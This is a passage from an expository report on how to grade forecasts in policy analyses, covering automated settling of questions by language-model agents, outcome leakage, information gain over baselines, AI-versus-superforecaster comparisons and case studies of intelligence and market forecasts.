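The developer had two models, GPT-5.1 and Grok-4.1, grade the predictions, and they agreed on 89% of the right-or-wrong verdicts. If their errors were independent, the formula used for two human raters would put each model's accuracy at about 94%. But both models search the same web and judge the same summaries, so they probably share some errors. For example, if a summary omits a speaker's hedge, both models can give the same unfair verdict.

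Most of the hosts did little better than a coin flip. Random mistakes in settling can't explain this, because with verdicts that are 94% accurate, a host who was right 60% of the time would still appear to be right 59% of the time. But a coin flip is only a fair comparison if each prediction was as likely to come true as not. If five of a host's ten predictions come true, the host did very well if informed people had given each one a 20% chance, and so expected two to come true, but badly if they had given each one 80%, and so expected eight. Without such baseline forecasts, 50% accuracy doesn't show whether a host is skilled.

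Changes in accuracy over time are also hard to interpret. One host's accuracy rose from 40% for predictions made in 2020 to 68% for those made in 2025. That might reflect better judgment, but by November 2025 only the short-term predictions from that year had outcomes, and they may have been easier. Predictions without a deadline cause a related problem, because they may eventually be marked right but can never be marked wrong. One host said that driving and warehouse jobs would disappear and that it was "just a matter of when". The system reasonably called this inconclusive.

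### Writing and settling 1,499 questions

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system, which FutureSearch built to test AI forecasters. The table shows how many questions remained after each step.

| Step | Method | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Collect starting texts | News articles and forecasts of company revenue | 2,500 texts |
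| Draft questions | An agent searches the web and proposes one to seven questions per text | 14,073 |
| Add settlement criteria | Another agent rewrites each draft | 14,073 |
| Filter and remove duplicates | Separate agents check each question, and a model compares similar ones | 1,499 |

A question passes the filter only if one agent rates its overall quality "great", another rates its clarity "great", and a third answers "very certainly yes" when asked whether an agent will be able to settle it. A fourth agent makes a quick forecast to detect trivial questions, but so few had forecasts below 2% or above 98% that the team kept them.

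The system wrote the questions in the autumn of 2025, with deadlines up to the end of the year, and settled them in January 2026. Three agents running Gemini 3 Pro judged every question. They disagreed on 131 (8.7%), and an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 gave a fourth opinion on those.

An expert forecaster then settled 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found four errors. The system had given the wrong answer to two questions, and it had answered two others that it should have annulled, which means declaring that a question has no valid outcome. If every error rate was equally plausible beforehand, the estimate is

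(4 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 4.9%

with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The same calculation suggests that 3.9% of the questions need annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. A separate group of expert forecasters was less impressed. They rejected 8.1% of a sample of 149 questions as ambiguous or flawed, and another 16.8% as trivial or uninteresting.

The system was much worse at flagging questions that it could not settle. The human expert annulled three of the 100, and the system flagged only one of those. Across the whole set, the system annulled five questions, all because Opus had marked them for annulment. The three Gemini agents alone would have annulled none.

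Bosse and colleagues measured this accuracy on questions that their system wrote itself and kept because they looked easy to settle. The system used the articles only as inspiration, so it did not have to preserve what anyone had predicted. It also discarded about eight of every nine draft questions. Someone grading a memo can't discard most of its predictions, because the ones left might be the least important.

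A coin flip is a poor baseline for these predictions. A forecaster who knew nothing and always answered "no" would have been right on about 71% of the 1,499 questions. Questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always settled as "no".

### When the evidence is hard to reach

The agents had trouble with websites that require filling in a form or clicking to load the data, and with finding single figures in long PDFs. They usually found the information anyway, because most facts also appear on other pages, but they sometimes misread these secondary sources.

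Establishing that an obscure event did not happen is especially hard. One question asked whether the US sanctions office would add at least five names connected with Venezuela to its list under certain orders. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they treated a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. That inference works for a military attack, which newspapers would report, but not for entries in a government database. Gemini also tended to rely on the snippets on Google's results page without checking whether the question's criteria allowed the source.

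Another question was whether the US transport department would list certain road-safety grants on its website between two dates. Gemini checked the current page, found a "last updated" date within the period and gave its verdict. Opus, depending on the prompt, either retrieved archived copies of the page or found that it could not verify the answer. A pipeline should therefore save copies of the official source at the deadline, while this is still easy.

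Accuracy also depends on the subject. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites a test in which a single-model system settled 99.7% of sports questions correctly, but only 84–85% of questions on politics and cryptocurrency. Questions drawn from policy analyses are closer to the second group.

Models can settle some hard cases once the evidence is available. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) compares models' answers with the final rulings on disputed Polymarket questions and finds close agreement when the models have controlled access to public information. But the models could not tell from the rules alone which questions would be disputed. Most disputes came from late, changing or inconsistent reports, which no one could have predicted by checking the wording. Flagging therefore has to be repeated at the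 deadline, even for questions that looked perfectly clear when written.

Settling errors do the most damage to the scores of confident forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 99% to events that happen 99% of the time, and the settler reverses one verdict in twenty at random. The events would then appear to happen only 94% of the time, so the honest forecast of 99% would get an expected log score of −0.41, while a forecast of 94% would get −0.32. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, prove a more general version of this result, in which random settling errors let forecasters score better by avoiding extreme probabilities. In practice, the log score is then no longer proper, and neither is an information gain calculated from it. A person could recheck the verdicts on all the extreme forecasts. Rechecking only the apparent failures would favour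 the forecaster.

### Questions written after the event

Waiting for deadlines is slow, so many researchers ask models about past events and have them answer as if they did not know the outcome. Such questions can give away the answer, because they are often based on news articles, which mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues quote a question from an existing dataset that asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, so a forecaster who knows how the dataset was made can answer "yes" without knowing anything about Detroit. By the team's rough judgment, over 90% of the questions in that dataset are too specific in this way.

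Paleka and colleagues measured how much a question's wording gives away its answer by training a small language model from 2021 on the questions, without news articles. On questions with four possible answers, where guessing gets 25%, the model reached up to 80% accuracy. When the team rebuilt the dataset with a newer model and better instructions, accuracy was still 55%. On yes-or-no questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, the small model got 55% and 59%, not far above the 50% for guessing.

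Questions written from the news also miss some outcomes. If a company closes in early 2025, journalists stop writing about it, and hardly anyone will later write a question about its third-quarter revenue that year. It would have been a reasonable question in 2024, and the answer would have been zero.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tried to reduce the bias by having a model change key names in each question, so that some of the altered questions would settle as "no". The later *Pitfalls* paper calls this a partial fix, because the altered questions are still too specific.

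Language models sometimes write questions that contain the answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a pipeline in which one model wrote about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles. A second model rejected 60% of them, most often because the article did not clearly support the given answer. Of the questions it then selected, over 40% contained the answer word for word, although the instructions had forbidden this. Rewriting or rejecting questions removed about 90% of these cases, and a text search removed the rest. A model trained on the unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting.

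A text search cannot catch wording that hints at the outcome. One published example asks who "will be confirmed as the new prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025". The question doesn't contain the answer, but its wording suggests that there will be a new prime minister by that day, which was uncertain some weeks earlier.

The same problem can affect old analyses. A model that extracts the battery memo's predictions in 2030 may have been trained on information about how much capacity the factories added, which can influence the threshold it chooses for "substantial". Extracting the predictions when the analysis appears avoids this. For older texts, one can use a model released before the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers' published training cutoff dates are unreliable, so only the release date is a firm limit.

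The choice of predictions can also reveal outcomes. If someone in 2025 grades only the forecasts from 2021 that have already settled, "Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100" can be included only if she died before 100, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Similarly, a forecast that a civil war will break out before 2036 can be included only if one has already begun. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions whose possible outcomes could all have been verified by the time of grading.

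### Search results from the future

Information about outcomes can also leak into the baseline forecast. To estimate what an informed person would have expected in 2026, a grader might ask a model to search for pages from before the memo appeared. Search engines can filter by date, but websites update old pages without changing the date, and current search rankings favour pages that later became important.

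*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) measures how much leaked outcomes improve a model's score. A model that received only clean pages had a Brier score of 0.24, about as bad as always answering 50%. With pages that revealed the outcome, its score was 0.108. *ForecastGym* (2026) reports that the problem persists in search services made for AI agents. One service removed every page with a late date but let through pages with no date, which were 61% of its results. A Gemini model using that service scored 0.080, far better than any model or the market achieved with evidence collected before the outcome was known.

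A leak like this makes an analysis look less informative than it was. Suppose the memo implied a 69% chance of at least 10 gigawatt-hours, and that outcome occurred. If the baseline forecast without the leaked pages is 40%, the information gain is log₂(0.69/0.40) = 0.79 bits. If the leaked pages raise the baseline to 90%, the gain becomes log₂(0.69/0.90) = −0.38 bits, and the memo looks misleading. The only dependable protection is to save the evidence, or the baseline forecast itself, when the analysis is published.

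### What it costs

Forethought estimates that checking one claim takes thousands of tokens, the word fragments AI companies charge for, and that assessing one person's track record costs between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. The cheapest system for settling questions mentioned in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems* costs about half a cent per question and is correct about 90% of the time. At that price, settling 1,499 questions would cost about $7.50.

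People are much slower. Bosse and colleagues found that careful settling by hand took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with help from AI. At that rate, the whole set would take about 325 hours. A person could instead review only the 131 questions on which the agents disagreed, which would take about 28 hours. Checking a random sample of 100 of the remaining questions for mistakes that all the agents share would take another 22 hours.

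If a single memo contains twenty predictions, a person could settle them all in a little over four hours, so automation saves little time. Settling predictions is also only part of the work. Arb's report on the predictions of three science-fiction writers took about eight person-weeks, including five to collect the texts, a step Spicer did not try to automate. A single memo requires little collecting, and the person's time is best spent comparing each extracted prediction with the author's own sentence before the outcome is known.

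## When does a correct prediction show that an analysis was informative?

If demand for grid batteries grows, sentence (a) of the battery memo is correct, but the adviser deserves little credit because everyone expected that growth. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that the less probable a claim is beforehand, the more content it has. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he compares a forecast of rain on Friday with a forecast of rain on Friday and fine weather on Saturday. The second forecast contains more information and is less likely to come true, since it fails if either day turns out differently. Popper therefore wanted scientists to propose bold theories and then try hard to refute them.

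But a prediction shouldn't get credit just for being bold. An adviser who predicts that the subsidy will bring 500 gigawatt-hours of new capacity is making a bold forecast that will probably be wrong. A useful measure has to give more credit for improbable predictions that come true and deduct credit for those that don't.

### Information gain

Information gain compares the probability that the analysis gave to an event, *q*, with the baseline forecast, *b*:

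- If the event happens, the gain is log₂(q / b).
- If it doesn't happen, the gain is log₂((1 − q) / (1 − b)).

In both cases this is the log score of the analysis minus the log score of the baseline. *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (2026), a paper on weather forecasts, describes this difference as a reduction in surprise, where surprise is the log score with its sign reversed.

An analysis can't gain more than the baseline's surprise, because no forecast can assign more than 100% probability to what happened. If the baseline for growing demand is 97%, sentence (a) can gain at most log₂(1/0.97) = 0.04 bits by being right. Correct predictions can gain more when the baseline considered them less likely, which is Popper's point. The maximum is 1.32 bits for a baseline of 40% and 6.64 bits for a baseline of 1%.

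Wild guesses still lose bits on average. Suppose the adviser gives a 70% probability to events with a baseline of 1%. Each success gains 6.13 bits and each failure loses 1.72. If the baseline is right and only one in a hundred of these events happens, the average score is −1.64 bits per prediction.

### Why an honest author gains on average

Suppose that an author is honest and well calibrated, so that events given a probability of *q* happen with frequency *q*. Weighting the two possible gains by how often they occur gives

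expected gain = q log₂(q / b) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q) / (1 − b))

Mathematicians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence between *q* and *b*, or D(q, b) for short. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The proof needs only the fact that the natural logarithm of a positive number *x* is never more than x − 1. Using this for x = b/q and for x = (1 − b)/(1 − q) gives

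q ln(b / q) + (1 − q) ln((1 − b) / (1 − q)) ≤ (b − q) + (q − b) = 0

The left side is the expected gain with its sign reversed, measured in natural logarithms, so the expected gain cannot be negative. A calibrated author gains on average unless they agree with the baseline, in which case they gain nothing.

Real authors are not perfectly calibrated. If the events happen with some other frequency *r*, the expected gain is

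D(r, b) − D(r, q)

which is positive when the author's probability is closer to the true frequency than the baseline is, by this measure of distance.

The table compares two memos with ten predictions each. The cautious memo assigns a probability of 97% to events that everyone else also puts at 97%. The bold memo assigns 70% to events with a baseline of 40%, and the table shows two possible outcomes for it.

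| Memo | Predictions that came true | Memo's Brier score | Baseline's Brier score | Information gain per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 9.7 expected | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0 |
| Bold | 7 of 10 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.27 bits |
| Bold | 4 of 10 | 0.33 | 0.24 | −0.28 bits |

For the second row, the calculation is 0.7 × log₂(0.70/0.40) + 0.3 × log₂(0.30/0.60) = 0.565 − 0.3 = 0.265. The cautious memo has a far better Brier score than the bold one, even though nobody could have learned anything from it. In the third row, the baseline was right and the author was overconfident.

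With only ten predictions, the result depends heavily on chance. The bold memo has a positive gain if at least six come true. If its 70% probability is exactly right, fewer than six will come true about 15% of the time. If the baseline is right instead, at least six will still come true about 17% of the time. These figures assume that the ten events are independent. Chance matters even more if they all depend on the price of lithium.

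The Brier score can also measure improvement over a baseline. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) gives the equivalent of D for both rules, and for the Brier score it is the squared difference, (q − b)². For the bold memo that is 0.09, the difference between 0.30 and 0.21 in the table. But the squared difference is the same whether an analysis raises a probability from 50% to 60% or from 1% to 11%. In bits, the expected gain is 0.03 in the first case and 0.24 in the second. Bits seem the better unit for a memo that warns of a rare disaster, since the warning raised the estimated probability elevenfold.

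*A Probabilistic WxChallenge Proposal* (2025), a plan for scoring a weather-forecasting contest, gives another reason to prefer bits: gains on different variables can be added up. This needs some care with a memo, because factories that add 10 gigawatt-hours have also added 5, and summing the gains on both thresholds counts much of the same information twice. The total also doesn't measure how much the predictions matter for a decision.

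### What the Brier score's components leave out

The formula that splits the Brier score into uncertainty, discrimination and miscalibration comes from the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who published it in 1973. It has two steps. Take all the forecasts with the same probability *p*, and let *s* be the share of those events that happened. Their average Brier score is

s(1 − p)² + (1 − s)p² = (p − s)² + s(1 − s)

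The first term on the right is miscalibration, and the second is the uncertainty that remains within the group. When four of the bold memo's ten predictions come true, the terms are 0.09 and 0.24, which add up to 0.33.

The second step compares the groups. Averaged over the groups, the remaining uncertainty equals the total uncertainty, f(1 − f), minus discrimination, which is the average of (s − f)². As before, *f* is the share of all events that happened. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every proper scoring rule has such a decomposition. For the log score, the uncertainty is the score that the base rate *f* would get as a forecast, and *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* draws out a simple consequence. If the baseline is the base rate, then

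information gain = discrimination − miscalibration

with everything in bits. Of the three hypothetical forecasters who judged ten events, five of which happened, Anna always said 50% and gains nothing. Ben's calibrated forecasts of 80% and 20% gain 0.28 bits each. Carla sorted the events perfectly, which is worth a full bit, but her badly chosen numbers cost 0.92 bits, so only 0.08 remain.

However, discrimination is a poor substitute for information gain over an informed baseline. The bold memo gave all ten events the same probability, so its discrimination is zero even when seven of its predictions come true. Its author knew that such events would happen 70% of the time rather than 40%, but the decomposition does not count that knowledge, because it measures everything from a base rate that nobody knew until afterwards.

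### Which of two calibrated forecasters knows more?

The statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg asked how to compare forecasters who are all calibrated. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) retells their example of two weathermen. One gives the same forecast every day, the long-run frequency of rain. The other forecasts 100% on days when it rains and 0% on all other days. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first is the least refined forecaster possible and the second is the most refined.

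Between these extremes, one calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if adding random noise to the first's forecasts could reproduce the second's. Suppose somebody copies Ben's forecasts, switches a random third of them between high and low, and then writes 60% for high and 40% for low. The copied forecasts are still calibrated. In the new "high" group, two thirds of the events happen 80% of the time and one third happen 20% of the time, which averages to 60%. But the copied forecasts contain no information beyond Ben's. Under any proper scoring rule, the more refined forecaster expects to score at least as well.

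Many pairs of forecasters can't be ranked this way. Suppose Dora, like Ben, judges a long series of events, half of which happen. She gives 100% to a quarter of them and 33% to the rest, and she is calibrated too. Ben has the better Brier score (0.160 against 0.167), but Dora has the better log score (−0.69 against −0.72). Which of them is more informative depends on who is using the forecasts. Someone who will act only if an event is at least 90% certain can use Dora's forecasts but not Ben's. Someone who acts on anything above 30% can use only Ben's, because all of Dora's are above that threshold.

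*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) proposes a measure for such cases, the "informativeness gap". For two calibrated forecasters, the gap is zero exactly when one is at least as informative as the other for every purpose. It can also compare forecasters when each is more informative for some purposes.

Even a perfect comparison of probabilities would miss part of what an analysis contains. *Refinement as a Service* (2026) points out that two signals with the same calibrated probability can carry different information. Two memos might both put the chance of new capacity at 50%, while only one explains that the outcome depends entirely on a court ruling in March. After the ruling, a reader of that memo will know much more about whether to expect new capacity than a reader of the other.

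### Choosing the baseline

Information gain always means gain over something, and there are four common choices.

| Baseline | What it represents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How often similar events have happened | Ignores everything specific to the case |
| Market price | What traders were willing to bet | Exists for few of the questions in a memo |
| Crowd forecast | The combined judgment of many people | Slow and expensive to collect for new questions |
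| Language model without the memo | What a well-read outsider could have worked out | Varies greatly with the model and its sources |

A weak baseline makes safe predictions look informative. If the baseline for every prediction is 50%, sentence (a) gains log₂(0.97/0.50) = 0.96 bits when demand grows. That is more than the 0.79 bits the memo would gain from a correct 69% forecast of new capacity with a 40% baseline.

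The choice of baseline doesn't affect a ranking if all the analyses answer the same questions, because the same baseline score is subtracted from each. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by a group that builds forecasting systems, proves this and confirms it on 25 rounds of ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters. But memo writers choose their own subjects, so their predictions differ in difficulty, and a bad baseline can produce the wrong ranking.

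Results on ForecastBench show how much the baseline matters. In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, the computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026) compared four leading AI systems with simple baselines on past questions. On questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, none was significantly better than the market price. On questions about data series such as share prices, the baseline was only a base rate for each type of question, and two of the four beat it. Grok, one of those two, scored 4.9 points below the market price on the first kind of question, though not significantly, and 4.7 points above the base rate on the second. Murphy calls the base rate a weak baseline because it isn't specific to the question. His own system beat the market price in a test on past questions with precautions against leaked outcomes.

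Few forecasters have matched a market price in live use. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market and that, after correction for the number of tests, none did demonstrably better. The benchmark's index gives 50 points for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect forecasts. Copying the price that forecasters were shown would earn 70.9. The benchmark's own simple language-model forecasters scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't. Without the price, they were hardly better than always answering 50%, so almost any sensible memo would appear to add information if they were the baseline.

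The best AI forecasters are much better than this. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all dated from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone. It added that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells human forecasts, but the age of the human forecasts in the comparison is a weakness, as the institute acknowledges.

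Newer comparisons avoid that weakness. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a Metaculus contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap was far too small to be significant. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026. However, the Cup's questions covered only about four months, and forecasts over several years remain largely untested. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialized systems. It also reports that experts still consider AI worse than top humans at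 conditional questions, such as what producers would do if the ministry withdrew the subsidy.

A specialized AI forecaster is probably the best baseline available for most questions in a memo, and it is cheap. The *Hindustan Times* article reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. The forecaster must not see the memo. Anyone who publishes an information gain should name the system and the date, because the same memo will show a smaller gain over next year's model. A busy minister may still learn a great deal from a memo that shows no gain over the best AI forecaster, so it makes sense to also report the gain over a base rate or an ordinary reader's forecast.

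An analysis can contain new information even if its gain is negative. Carla's forecasts would have been perfect if someone had known how to correct her numbers, and an overconfident memo can improve a forecast that combines it with the market price. The *Frontier LLMs* paper measures this contribution by how much better the price and the forecast together fit the outcomes than the price alone does. General-purpose models from 2024 to May 2026 added only about 0.001 bits. Human superforecasters added about 0.13 bits, though this figure comes from a single round with 23 people. The method needs hundreds or thousands of forecasts, because a combination fitted to a small sample overstates the improvement. It therefore can't be used on a single memo, but it could be used on a think tank's whole output.

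### Scoring a whole text

Some computer scientists have tried to score whole texts directly while keeping the advantage of proper scoring rules, that honesty pays. Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, used a course in which students review each other's homework. The instructor's reviews of the same homework serve as the truth. The method has four steps:

1. A language model summarizes the instructor's reviews of one assignment as a list of points, such as whether a proof has a gap.
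2. It records what each of those reviews says about each point. The frequencies become the prior, which does the work of a baseline forecast.
3. It reads a student's review and marks each point as "agree", "disagree" or "not applicable".
4. A proper scoring rule compares the student's answers with the instructor's.

Suppose that 20% of the submissions have a particular gap. One of the rules, put on a scale from 0 to 1, then gives these scores:

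| The student's review | If there is a gap | If there is no gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the gap | 1 | 0.375 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Calls the proof complete | 0 | 0.625 |

Finding a rare mistake earns a higher score than correctly reporting that there is no mistake. Popper likewise thought that a correct prediction should count for more when it was unlikely beforehand. A student who knows only that 20% of submissions have the gap expects a score of 0.5 from any of the three reviews, so guessing doesn't raise the expected score. Wu and Hartline found that scores from their method matched the students' overall course grades better than the instructor's marks for the reviews did.

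A proper scoring rule can still give too much weight to trivial points. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches among the proper rules for the one whose scores come closest to those of an instructor or a language-model judge. The resulting score weights points roughly as the instructor does, and honest reporting still earns the highest expected score. The method requires the instructor's marks as well as the instructor's reviews.

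Both methods would be hard to use on a strategy memo. They assume that a reviewer either knows the truth about a point or knows nothing beyond the prior, which is reasonable for homework but not for an adviser who writes "likely". They also estimate the prior from many reviews of the same assignment, and there is no comparable set of memos with known outcomes. A grader could replace that prior with a baseline forecast for each point, but this would be close to extracting and scoring the predictions one by one.

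Xu and colleagues showed that rewritten texts easily fool language-model judges, and they developed an alternative that needs only a reference text. A model splits the reference into single statements and judges whether the text under review supports each one. It then does the same with a reference on an unrelated subject, and the second result counts against the first. Generalities that fit any subject support both references and cancel out, much as a safe prediction gains nothing over its baseline. The researchers ran 30 tests in which they rewrote texts to inflate their scores, and none succeeded against this metric. The metric penalized damaged texts in 34 of 37 tests. Its correlation with human ratings was between 0.20 and 0.47, mostly lower than that of the judges.

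In theory, rewriting a text without new knowledge cannot increase the information it shares with an independent reference. For a memo, the metric's weak point is the choice of reference. If the reference is another analyst's memo on the same subject, the score measures agreement, and a correct warning that nobody else gave does not raise it. An auditor's report on the subsidy, written in 2030, would be a better reference, with a report on an unrelated subsidy as the contrast. The score would then depend on what happened, but Xu and colleagues tested their metric on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions, not on forecasts.

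## What was found when published analyses were graded?

Intelligence agencies seldom record how accurate their forecasts were, and few other authors do. When someone has checked, the grade has often depended on which sentences they counted and what they compared them with. One Wall Street forecaster failed a first test and passed a second, although both used his editorials from the same years. A scenario about AI got a higher mark in August 2026 than in February, after its authors changed the list of graded items.

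### Six years of Canadian intelligence reports

From March 2005 to December 2011, fifteen analysts at Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes about foreign affairs for senior officials, assigned numerical probabilities to most of their forecasts about the Middle East and Africa. They chose from nine values, such as 10%, 25%, 60% and 90%. In one forecast, they gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Mandel and Barnes started with every judgment in the reports and removed those they could not score.

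| Judgments | Number left |
|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| With a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| With a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| By a single analyst and with complete data | 1,514 |

Only 39% of the judgments got a score. The rest included the quarter of all judgments that explained past or current events and the 15% that were conditional, like the battery memo's sentence about producers moving abroad.

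Two experts from outside the division judged the outcomes. They divided the forecasts between them but both judged the same 50 as a check, and agreed on 90% of those. The average Brier score was 0.074, and 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The score splits up as follows:

0.074 = 0.240 (uncertainty) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.016 (miscalibration)

The analysts' discrimination was 76% of the uncertainty, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in Tetlock's earlier research. The fourteen documents that Lehner and colleagues scored were also well calibrated, but their discrimination was much poorer.

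More experienced analysts did better. When an event that happened was compared with one that didn't, senior analysts had given the higher probability to the event that happened about 95% of the time, and junior analysts about 91%.

The analysts' main fault was too little confidence. Their forecasts were on average 7.6 percentage points too close to 50%, and the gap was larger on difficult subjects and on those that mattered more to policy makers. But they rarely gave probabilities between 40% and 60%. Mandel and Barnes think the analysts followed a professional norm of being informative without overstating their case, since they had to defend each forecast to managers and other sceptical readers.

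A grader can correct this kind of timidity afterwards. Mandel and Barnes used a formula that pushes every probability *p* away from 50%:

new probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

The best-performing value, *a* = 2.2, turns 75% into 92% and 90% into 99%. It cut the typical distance between forecasts and frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points, or to 4.6 when the results were rounded to the nine values the analysts already used. New forecasts would probably improve less, because *a* was chosen using the same forecasts it corrected, and the paper advises other agencies to study their own record first. The rounding also turned 90% into 100%, which would be reckless under the log score because a wrong forecast at 100% receives an infinite penalty.

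### What the score leaves out

About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had unclear outcomes. Mandel and Barnes tested how much this mattered by counting these events as a quarter, half or three quarters true, depending on the evidence, and the Brier score rose to 0.090. In a second test, they assigned 50% to forecasts that used only words such as "could", and the score was 0.097. Both scores are still good, though the first test's assumption is mild. If every forecast with an unclear outcome had been wrong at 90% confidence, the average score would have been about 0.22. That is very unlikely, but the true score could be noticeably higher than 0.090.

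The analysts wrote their numbers only in internal versions of the reports, so the officials who received the finished ones saw words such as "almost certain" instead. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about ten years of this research and found that accuracy drops substantially if readers rely on their own interpretation of such words. The score of 0.074 therefore measures the accuracy of what the analysts believed, which was higher than the accuracy of what officials understood from the finished reports.

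### Were the questions easy?

Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers doubted that the Canadian results were comparable to his. His experts were promised anonymity and had often forecast five or more years ahead, whereas 59% of the Canadian forecasts covered less than six months and 96% less than a year (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014, *Judging political judgment*). More than half of the Canadian forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, meaning the analyst was within ten percentage points of the outcome.

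Those figures imply that the remaining forecasts averaged about 0.14 or worse. This average doesn't show how well the analysts did on hard questions, because the remaining forecasts include all of their failures but are missing many of their successes.

Mandel and Barnes had experts label each forecast as easier or harder, and the experts labeled 55% of them harder. Tetlock and Mellers ask, "Harder than what?" The experts chose the labels after the outcomes were known, and events tend to look more predictable in hindsight. The outcome can also mislead raters about how hard a question was. Suppose the question is whether Chinese and Japanese forces will have a fatal clash by a certain date, and they don't. The rater calls the question easy, but one nervous junior officer could have made it very hard. A forecaster who gave the clash a 20% chance may have understood the situation better than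 one who gave it 1%, yet gets a worse score.

Tetlock and Mellers also object that the Brier score treats false positives and false negatives alike. An analyst whose only error was about the outbreak of a world war would score very well, but no one would admire that record. They admit that this objection also applies to Tetlock's own work.

They had some evidence that the conditions explain the difference. Their research group had won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The tournament's questions covered similar periods, and the group's best teams had Brier scores close to those of the Canadian analysts. But the tournament used different questions, so this comparison has the same weakness they criticise.

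A larger study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), tested whether analysts did well because their questions were easy. It took 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and converted their verbal probabilities into numbers. If easy questions explained the analysts' record, the analysts should have done worse on the key judgments, which reports put first because they matter most, but they did equally well. If the forecasts of at most 5% or at least 95% were the easy ones, they should have separated events from non-events best, but the less certain forecasts did so better.

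That is decent evidence against padding, but weaker evidence that the reports were informative, because the study compared the analysts only with one another and with various guessing strategies. Nobody gave the original 1,514 questions to well-read outsiders at the time. The reports contained a lot of new information if such an outsider would have scored 0.15, but very little if the outsider would have scored 0.08.

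The forecasts in the larger study were also worded less precisely, and 1,609 of them (44%) were too vague for Mandel and Barnes to translate into probabilities. When they assigned each of these a probability of 50%, the full set still did much better than guessing.

### One forecaster, two verdicts

A grader can reach the wrong verdict on a market forecast by choosing the wrong comparison, even though share prices show fairly clearly what happened. William Peter Hamilton wrote editorials for the *Wall Street Journal* and was the main advocate of the Dow Theory, a method of judging the market's direction from its past movements. In the early 1930s the economist Alfred Cowles tested Hamilton's forecasts. He used 255 editorials, according to a summary by LeCompte, who reviews financial research for investors. The test seemed to show that Hamilton could not forecast the market.

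*The Dow Theory* (Brown, Goetzmann and Kumar, 1998) reanalysed the editorials and concluded the opposite. Its main change was to adjust for risk. An investor who follows a forecaster's advice to sell is out of the market part of the time and avoids some of its swings. An investor who always owns shares bears every swing and normally earns a higher return for it, so comparing their returns without adjusting for risk is unfair.

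The following numbers are invented. They assume that a safe investment such as a government bond pays 4% a year.

| | Always owning shares | Following the editorials |
|---|---|---|
| Average return per year | 10% | 9% |
| Volatility (standard deviation of returns) | 20% | 12% |
| Exposure to the market | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Alpha | 0 | 2% |

On plain returns, the editorials lose by one percentage point. The Sharpe ratio divides the return above the safe rate by the volatility, so it is (9 − 4) / 12 = 0.42 for the editorials and (10 − 4) / 20 = 0.30 for the market. Alpha is the return beyond what an investor could have earned with the same exposure and no forecasts at all. Here that investor would keep half the money in shares and half in the safe investment, and earn

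4% + 0.5 × (10% − 4%) = 7%

Following the editorials returned 9%, so their alpha is 2%. The investor with half in shares is equivalent to a baseline forecast, because they take the same risk as Hamilton's followers but know nothing about when to take it.

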